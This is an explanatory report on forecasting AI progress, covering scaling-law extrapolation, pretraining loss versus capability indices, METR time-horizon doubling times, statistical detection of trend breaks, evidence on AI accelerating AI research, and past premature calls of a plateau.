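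OpenAI successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Extrapolation would have failed, however, on a test of judging whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, but GPT-4 did very well.

More recent attempts have had mixed results too. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a series of small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight standard tests. On four tests, the predictions were within 2 points for both models. On the other four, they were off by 6.9 points on average. Scores on those four tests fluctuated from one saved copy of a model to the next late in training, so part of the error was unpredictable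 noise.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) uses past models to compare six methods of forecasting the performance of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's comparisons of models' answers, and then convert it into a score. The extra step may help because a general measure averages out the quirks of individual tests, but every conversion adds its own error.

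### What happens after pretraining

All of these methods work less well when developers change what they do after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which made o3 a reasoning model. The comparison comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also says that loss can still be used to forecast how strong a model will be before reinforcement learning.

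oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives more of the figures. The losses were about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3. The scores are on an index labelled AECI, which, like the ECI, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If 5 points are worth about one doubling of the time horizon, as they once were on the ECI, someone who had known o3's loss exactly would still have missed more than four doublings. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either model, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Ranking the three by loss would have put the wrong one first.

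Developers introduce reasoning models only once, so o3 could have been a one-off. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect among 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so someone who looked only at loss would have missed about half of their progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the proportion is the same for the leading companies' private models.

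Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of the progress in between came from later training. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stayed on its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a longer output, so better next-word prediction need not make a model proportionally better at reasoning over thousands of words. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, a forecaster who relied on loss would have underestimated OpenAI's models for almost three years and might then have overestimated them.

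### Three doubling times

Because loss is such an indirect guide, forecasters often extrapolate a measure of ability itself. The best model had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours in late November 2025. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = 5 × 2^(t/d)

Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of about 7 months, and fits to more recent models give shorter ones. Suppose three forecasters choose 7, 4 and 3.6 months, and all assume the curve won't level off.

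| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 13 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9 hours | 18 hours | 177 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 48 hours | 2,560 hours |
| 3.6 months | 16 hours | 61 hours | 5,120 hours |

The slowest and fastest forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8 after six months, 3.4 after 13 months and 29 after three years. This factor doubles about every 7.4 months. For the coding team, looking six months ahead, it may not matter much which forecast is right. The official, looking three years ahead, has to prepare for anything from a month of one person's work to about two and a half years of it.

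The two forecasters disagree by a factor of 29 about the horizon, but the disagreement looks smaller when they predict a date. The one with the 7-month doubling time expects models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about November 2028, and the one with the 3.6-month doubling time expects it 17 months earlier, in about June 2027. An official can avoid some of the problem by writing a rule that applies when models reach a given level, rather than on a calendar date, provided somebody can measure the level.

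The table leaves out the random shocks in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much they matter. Its 60% range ran from about 15 to 40 hours, so the top was 2.7 times the bottom. With six years of past data, the formula implies that a range that wide at one year should widen to a factor of about 7 at three years, or about 11 with the correction for correlated shocks.

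Both are well short of 29 because the formula treats the underlying rate of progress as fixed. Our three forecasters disagree because the rate may have changed, which is a larger source of uncertainty than ordinary noise around a known rate. It also makes it harder to choose which past data to use. Farmer and Lafond did better with longer records, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Using the whole record therefore mixes in an older, slower rate, while using only the recent part leaves very few data points.

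### The same multiple can mean different amounts of progress

Each step in the table is one doubling, so the steps look equally hard. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and allowed the difficulty added by each doubling to vary.

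Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes had similar chances of success at every task length, even though their horizons are almost two doublings apart.

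This affects the long-run trend less than one might expect, because the flat stretch is short and each system's score depends on its results across the whole range of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their own estimates of the systems' ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, almost coincided with METR's.

The larger problem is extrapolating beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take a person about 30 hours. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same past that point. Difficulty could again rise little with task length, which would make horizons shoot up with little real improvement, or it could rise steeply, which would make them seem to stall. Every figure in the table's last column is in that unmeasured range.

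Equal steps on the ECI aren't necessarily equal increases in capability, because the statistical model sets their size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, on which the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Lewis also doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other when both show progress speeding up in 2024. People design benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so a quirk in how they choose tasks could produce the speedup in both measures.

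## Breakthroughs and accelerations

The three forecasters who disagreed by a factor of 29 had each assumed a different rate of progress. The actual rate changed around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, and there are signs that it changed again in 2026. A builder who extrapolates from a trend needs to know how soon people can detect such a change and whether they can predict it.

### Telling a jump from a trend break

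When a new model scores above the trend, nobody can tell on the day of its release whether the surplus is noise, a jump or a trend break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score on an index has been rising by 8 points a year, and a new model scores 6 points above that trend line. Its score may overstate its ability, which is still on the old line (noise). Its developer may have found a one-off gain that moves the line up by 6 points without changing its slope (a jump). Or progress may have sped up to 15 points a year (a trend break). A year later, the best score would be about 2 points above the new model's if the surplus was noise, 8 after a jump, and 15 after a trend break.

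Statisticians look for a break by fitting the data twice, once with a straight line and once with a line that bends. They try many dates for the bend and keep the one that leaves the smallest squared errors. The bent line has more freedom, so it fits at least as well even if nothing has changed. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by penalising every extra number the fit has to choose:

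AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted quantities. A straight line has two (a starting level and a slope), and a bent line has four. The line with the lower AIC is preferred.

Epoch AI applied this method to the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. The straight line had an AIC of 48.8 and the bent line 43.6. The bent line scored better despite its extra penalty of 4 because it cut the squared errors by about 42%. By the usual conversion, the difference in AIC gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the bent line. Its slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration.

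The size and date of the break are less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI resampled its data at random and refitted the lines, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out just after that, in September 2024. The estimated dates probably fall before the release because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, which rules out a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and also began to rise faster, the fitted line would have to bend earlier to reach the higher scores.

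Breaks take months to detect because a change of slope has almost no effect at first. With Epoch AI's slopes, the best score would be only 1.8 points above the old line after three months, 3.6 after six and 7.1 after a year. The margin of error on a recent model's ECI score is often 2 to 4 points either way. If a record-setting model appears every three months and its score is typically off by 2 points, then after six months an estimate of the new slope would typically be off by 5.7 points a year, and after a year by 2.5. Only the later estimate is precise enough to show a change of 7.1 points a year with any confidence.

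Slow measurement adds to the delay. METR warns that it may have no figure for a model until some time after release, and that it skips some releases. In March 2026, Cotra had to interpret a single new result, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had come out two and a half months after one with a time horizon of about five hours. Its expected horizon was about 6.4 hours if horizons were doubling every 7 months, and about 8.1 hours if they were doubling every 3.6 months. METR's estimate was too uncertain to distinguish between the two rates.

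### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

A bent line can fit the data better than a straight one even if progress sped up smoothly. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore compared eight curves, including a straight line, a bent line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that steepen continuously. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted the curves to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

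It judged the curves by cross-validation, fitting each curve to the earlier part of the data, checking how well it predicted the next six months, then adding one more data point and repeating. A curve that only fits the noise in past scores will predict later ones badly, so the method penalises excess flexibility without needing a formula like the AIC.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models jumped once in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the 2024 break was probably both a jump and a change of slope. But several continuously steepening curves did almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Such curves can nearly match over six months and still differ widely after three years.

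WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Someone building a product that writes legal advice therefore has much less reason to assume that the rate of progress doubled in 2024.

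METR's estimated doubling time for AI time horizons has shortened too. Kwa and colleagues put it at 7 months in March 2025, but noted signs of a faster pace in a handful of recent models. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for the version of the chart used before November 2026. On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, it was about 3.6 months. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 raises a year's growth in the horizon from 3.3-fold to 10-fold.

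Some of that change could come from the new tasks rather than the models. The uneven scale that Fithian found is a less likely cause, because it should have slowed the growth. In 2023 and 2024, the best models were moving through the range between 3 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability lengthened their horizons a lot. After they left that range around the end of 2024, steady progress in ability should have lengthened their horizons more slowly, but the horizons grew faster.

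A few people had expected something like o1-preview. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built AI systems that play poker and was joining OpenAI, wrote about making language models think before they answer, as game-playing programs do. He suggested that this might one day make them 1,000 times better than GPT-4. Three months before o1-preview, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and to correct their own mistakes.

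Both identified the right method, and both had links to the company that introduced it. An outsider who read them could have raised their estimate of the odds of a break in the trend, but would have learned little about when it would come or how large it would be. Nobody could have drawn Epoch AI's separate trend line for reasoning models in August 2024, because there were no reasoning models to plot.

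### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The evidence for a second break comes mainly from the data OpenAI published in November 2026. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and according to Techkoll, METR's range is roughly four to ten.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. OpenAI's models would enter that range around April 2027 and leave it by June at the new rate of progress, but at the old rate they would enter it in 2029 and leave it in 2030.

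Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges that it used little text for the test. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer method produces 10% fewer pieces, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has a loss per piece about 11% higher. That could have hidden progress after GPT-4 and made the curve look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

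One explanation for the break is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Another is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements it could not apply until it solved its training problems. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the training problems were solved, OpenAI could apply the whole backlog and use computing power it had not been able to use before. gw thinks five or six months was long enough to do this in one or more steps, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

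The earlier data fit the backlog explanation well. The loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a backlog should produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, and the flat years are as unusual as the steep ones compared with that average.

The timing also counts against AI assistance as the original cause. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guesses that better research methods take three to six months longer to take effect through pretraining than through later training. A base model that appeared in early 2026 therefore depends mostly on research from 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. AI assistance could still have kept the loss falling later in the year. dprkay cites OpenAI figures showing that spending on AI output by the heaviest users among its researchers roughly doubled between 10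 July and 15 August.

The two explanations imply different forecasts. If the cause is a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If the cause is that AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling at the same rate or faster. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so there was no sign of slowing by the end of 2026.

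Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own combined score, shows a change matching the break in the loss trend. In its note of 5 December, METR proposed that models differ in how well they use a longer output, and added that the balance between this skill and plain text prediction has shifted over time at OpenAI. Models can write at length in the tests behind both indices, so better reasoning could have raised the scores while the loss was flat. METR offers this only as a possibility, and it reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports.

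If the note is right, fairly steady progress in capability combined two uneven components, and a forecaster who saw only one of them would have found a break that mattered little to users. But the ECI is also hard to interpret. The best score rose from about 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, a gain of 20 points when the trend since 2024 implied about 15. The extra 5 points could come from errors in the two scores or from the first year of another break.

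The loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, though METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures in Chinese from a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November, an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April and roughly twice the earlier rate. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

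### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's best guess was that AI assistance explained most of the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

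Outsiders cannot check much of the October assessment. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to rely on its judgment. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

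Outsiders do have a chart of scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. dprkay redrew its trend lines in several ways. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. Starting the new line ten weeks later made it 1.69 times as steep. dprkay thought that progress had probably been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had doubled only recently, but that the error bars were wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

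The choice between these lines changes the forecast for next year. If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, next year's gain would be 15 points after a jump alone, about 24 with dprkay's smaller change of slope, and 30 if the rate has doubled. Under the old rule that 5 points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the highest and lowest forecasts imply time horizons that differ by a factor of eight.

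Even a true doubling need not be due to AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) splits the ECI record by company. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the best overall score is not rising four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that METR observed the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

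This explanation is simpler than self-improving AI, but it works only if Anthropic scaled up reasoning training long after releasing its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That model scored 140.5 on the company's internal index, compared with 132.9 for its predecessor of four months earlier. The two had almost the same pretraining loss, so some of the gain from reasoning training arrived well before the break. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted named hiring as one of the biggest factors, and a third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

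The overall trend can also steepen without any company speeding up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. Revenue excluding Google's Gemini grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year throughout, and Anthropic at about 10 times. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster. The trend in the best ECI score can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader.

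If AI assistance could double the pace of research, other leading companies should see some of the benefit. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published by The News International the next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures, at least for the period it covers.

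A single doubling is also different from an acceleration that feeds itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the loop that such an acceleration would need, in which better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces still better models. METR's finding made Davidson much more confident that better models supply more labour, but only slightly changed Davidson's view of the next step. Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster during the speed-up, which counts against the idea that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

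The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built its November 2026 forecast on METR's estimate, so the forecast has all the estimate's weaknesses. Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but could still go either way, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project seems to be. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's slope should stay where it is, and another year of scores should help to show whether it does. Until then, a builder should not treat the AI Futures Project's forecast as separate confirmation of METR's result.

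### Where algorithmic gains come from

How often to expect a break in the trend depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance. If it needs a tenth as much, that is a tenfold gain.

These gains now seem to matter more than the size of the largest training runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Someone who forecast Anthropic's progress from estimates of its training compute would have used the wrong figure and missed the main cause of that progress.

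Patel and Han compared two sources of such gains in a small-scale experiment. Better training data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and changes to the model gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total when counted in doublings. Improving data tends to be gradual work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from "fairly boring work" such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. Hundreds of such modest improvements would produce the smooth trend that makes extrapolation possible.

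Small experiments can miss the most important inventions, though, because some gains grow with the amount of compute. Suppose an old method and a new one both reduce the loss according to a power law, but the new one has a larger exponent. If C is the compute used by the old method, in multiples of the amount at which the two are equally good, then

gain = C^(1 − b_old / b_new)

If the old exponent is 90% of the new one, the gain grows from 2.5 times at C = 10,000 to 10 times at C = 10 billion. A university testing the new method on small models would therefore see only a modest improvement, even though the method would be a breakthrough for a company with a large data centre.

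*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed individual innovations from small models accounted for a gain of less than 10 times, and other innovations in the literature accounted for another factor of less than 10. After testing how the gains changed with scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 6,930 times. Most of it came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer.

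The two results are compatible because Patel and Han's describes small models, where data matters most, while Gundlach and colleagues' describes the largest models, where one invention can dominate. Gundlach and colleagues' result also means that algorithmic progress partly depends on growing budgets. If companies stopped scaling up training runs, they would lose some of the gains from new methods as well as those from compute. A forecaster who treats gains from methods and compute as separate would underestimate the resulting slowdown.

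### Which breakthroughs a trend already includes

The past trend in AI progress includes the effect of every discovery made during the period it covers. Better data, faster training methods and small design changes arrive all the time, so a forecaster who extends the trend already assumes more of them. Adding something for "the next breakthrough" would count those discoveries twice. Even a famous result may leave the forecast unchanged if results of that size have been arriving every year.

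Reasoning training disrupted the forecast because it gave developers a new way to turn compute into ability that they could keep scaling. A method that speeds up research would be more disruptive, since the rate of progress could keep increasing. A backlog disrupts forecasts only temporarily. A line fitted only to the flat years will predict too little progress, and one fitted only to the catch-up will predict too much, so it is safer to fit a line to both periods. An invention whose benefits grow with scale is the easiest to miss, because its early test results may look unremarkable.

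The ECI record covers about four years and has one clear industry-wide break. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 12% chance of another within six months and about a 53% chance within three years. This rate is very uncertain because it rests on one event, and counting the possible second break in 2026 would double it. The error from missing a break also grows with time. After a break as large as the one in 2024, the old trend would be too low by at most about 4 points at six months and 21 points at three years, which is almost as much as the whole rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The coding team can reasonably extend the recent trend and allow a small margin. The official should work out what the rule would do under at least two different slopes, because there is about an even chance of a break before the rule takes effect.

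## Plateaus and how to recognise one

The next break in the trend could be a slowdown. It would count as a plateau only if it lasted and the systems themselves were improving more slowly, but progress wouldn't have to stop. One disappointing quarter would be too short to count, but if growth in the best ECI score fell from 15 points a year to 3 and stayed at that rate, that would be a plateau.

### What can look like a plateau

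A chart can go flat because its test has run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. According to Fithian, METR then stopped updating the chart. By September it had shown no new record for four months, although the best ECI score rose by about 15 points between March and November.

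Records also stay flat between releases. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, GPT-5 has 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro has 150.3 in October, and no model beat that until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 on 18 November. The trend since 2024 implied a rise of more than 4 points in the three and a half months before Gemini 3 Pro, but the record rose by only 0.3. By early March 2026, the record was 8.6 points above GPT-5's score, almost exactly on the trend. Waiting six months before declaring a plateau is safer, because by then a complete stop would leave the record nearly 8 points below the trend, well outside the usual error of 2 to 4 points. If the rate of improvement halved instead, a gap that size would take about a year to appear.

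Customers can also be slow to use what models can already do. In his debate with Cotra, Narayanan attributed part of this delay to the harm errors can cause. OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, was more useful than a web shopping agent because a shopping agent takes actions that can do serious harm if they are wrong. Weak demand for shopping agents is therefore poor evidence of a plateau in the models. But Narayanan also thinks AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations, which would limit the speed of development as well as adoption. If so, usefulness in some jobs could plateau while test scores kept rising.

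### Why a levelling curve looks exponential until late

No process can grow exponentially forever. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. If x is the current level, then

growth rate = r × (1 − x/K)

Here r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The growth rate is only 5% lower than r when the curve reaches 5% of the ceiling, and 20% lower when it reaches 20%. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months while it is far below its ceiling. The table starts when the horizon reaches 5% of the ceiling and compares it with an exponential that keeps growing at r.

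| Share of the ceiling | Months elapsed | Current doubling time | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.2 months | 1.0 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 months | 1.2 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 months | 1.9 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 months | 4.8 |

By the time the two curves differ by about a factor of two, the horizon can double only once more. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so one such measurement can't reveal a gap of that size.

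A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would determine it. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that a little noise makes those unknowns very uncertain. If the errors are independent, more measurements will eventually separate the curves. But errors in measuring AI often affect many measurements at once. METR (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. An error that large in the longest horizons is about the size of the difference between the two curves after nine months.

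METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data, because it has seen no slowing and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling nearby. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the time horizons of models up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. Steady exponential growth reached a one-month horizon in about September 2028, one of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

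### The levelling curve of early 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

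A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point in the preprint's curve, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so unless the curve fits GPT-5 badly, its ceiling is below about 4.6 hours. METR had already measured a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives that horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its uncertainty interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling.

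The fit was also less impressive than it looked. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Their method gives almost all the weight to the last few models, because a 50% error on a four-minute horizon is only two minutes. They acknowledged that the two fits were not comparable.

The second model held up for longer. It multiplies a base capability by a reasoning factor, each of which follows its own logistic curve. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning curve was forecast to pass its own in June 2026. Multiplying such curves can produce growth that looks exponential for years, because one method speeds up while another slows down, but growth ends if developers stop finding new methods. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential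 until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

Each of the two factors can at most double once it passes its inflection point, so the horizon could rise to at most four times its mid-2026 level. A seven-month doubling time would have put that level at 6 or 7 hours, and so the ceiling at 28 hours or less. By November 2026, models were reportedly finishing tasks that take a person a working week. That doesn't establish a 50% horizon of a week on METR's original task set, but horizons on METR's own longer tasks were still doubling every few months.

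Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, still states that the inflection point has passed. Their forecast failed, but exponential growth may still depend on a continuing supply of new methods, as they argued.

### Earlier calls of a plateau

In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, forecast that growth in the computing power used for AI would soon slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as a landmark model of 2012, an increase of about five times each year. CSET argued that this growth could not continue because training was too expensive, chips were too scarce, and traffic between so many processors was too hard to manage. It expected further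 progress to come from better algorithms and hardware, and from more specialised systems.

Two years later, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI found that training compute for the leading models was still growing four to five times a year. CSET was right that algorithms would matter more, but compute growth had slowed only slightly, if at all, and general-purpose models were still the most capable.

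Two months after CSET, the psychologist Gary Marcus went further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, that returns might already be diminishing, and that reliable AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His forecast of capability proved wrong a year later, when GPT-4 scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on the MMLU exam. His complaint that language models make things up stayed true for much longer.

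The late 2024 reports of a plateau were right about pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling it up had plateaued, and leaks described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, replied that pretraining was only one part of development, and that developers were still making gains in later training and by letting models think for longer. OpenAI's pretraining loss did stay almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and reasoning models became the main source of progress.

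Then pretraining recovered. The steeper of Cotra and Denain's two lines begins in February 2026, and Raschka welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining is not plateauing. If gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training runs, the flat years there reflected one company's engineering trouble rather than a limit of the method, though an outsider in 2024 could hardly have told which it was.

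GPT-5's release in August 2025 renewed doubts about AI progress. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" GPT-5 had scored 2.9 points above o3, released less than four months earlier, while the trend implied a gain of nearly 5. A shortfall of 2 points is within the usual error. The gain was bound to disappoint anyone who expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the quiet autumn that followed probably added to the doubt. Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, the record was 24 points higher.

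Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts Ge and colleagues' curve at the top of a list of premature predictions of a plateau. The list also includes repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power, or the fall in birth rates, would level off. Because the list contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often such predictions fail. Airspeed records, which the post also discusses, did level off after three or four generations of engine.

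For someone with no other information, the post suggests applying Lindy's law to the trend. If the current era of AI began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that the trend ends within t years is t / (7 + t), which is 7% for six months, 22% for two years and 30% for three years. These are reasonable starting points, but a forecaster who knows something about the supply of chips, power, data and money should be able to improve on them.

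### Chips, power, data and money

Chips are the easiest of these to forecast, because manufacturers announce them years ahead and installing them takes a long time. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expects only a fraction of the build-out to be complete in 2028 and most of it in 2029. Nesov points out that these systems also determine how large a model a company can serve to all its users. A shortage can therefore hold back products even after the company has trained a better model.

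Power has similar lead times. A large data centre needs permits, a site and either a grid connection or its own generators. Much of the capacity for the next two years is therefore already visible as construction, so forecasts of available power are fairly good over that period and much worse beyond it.

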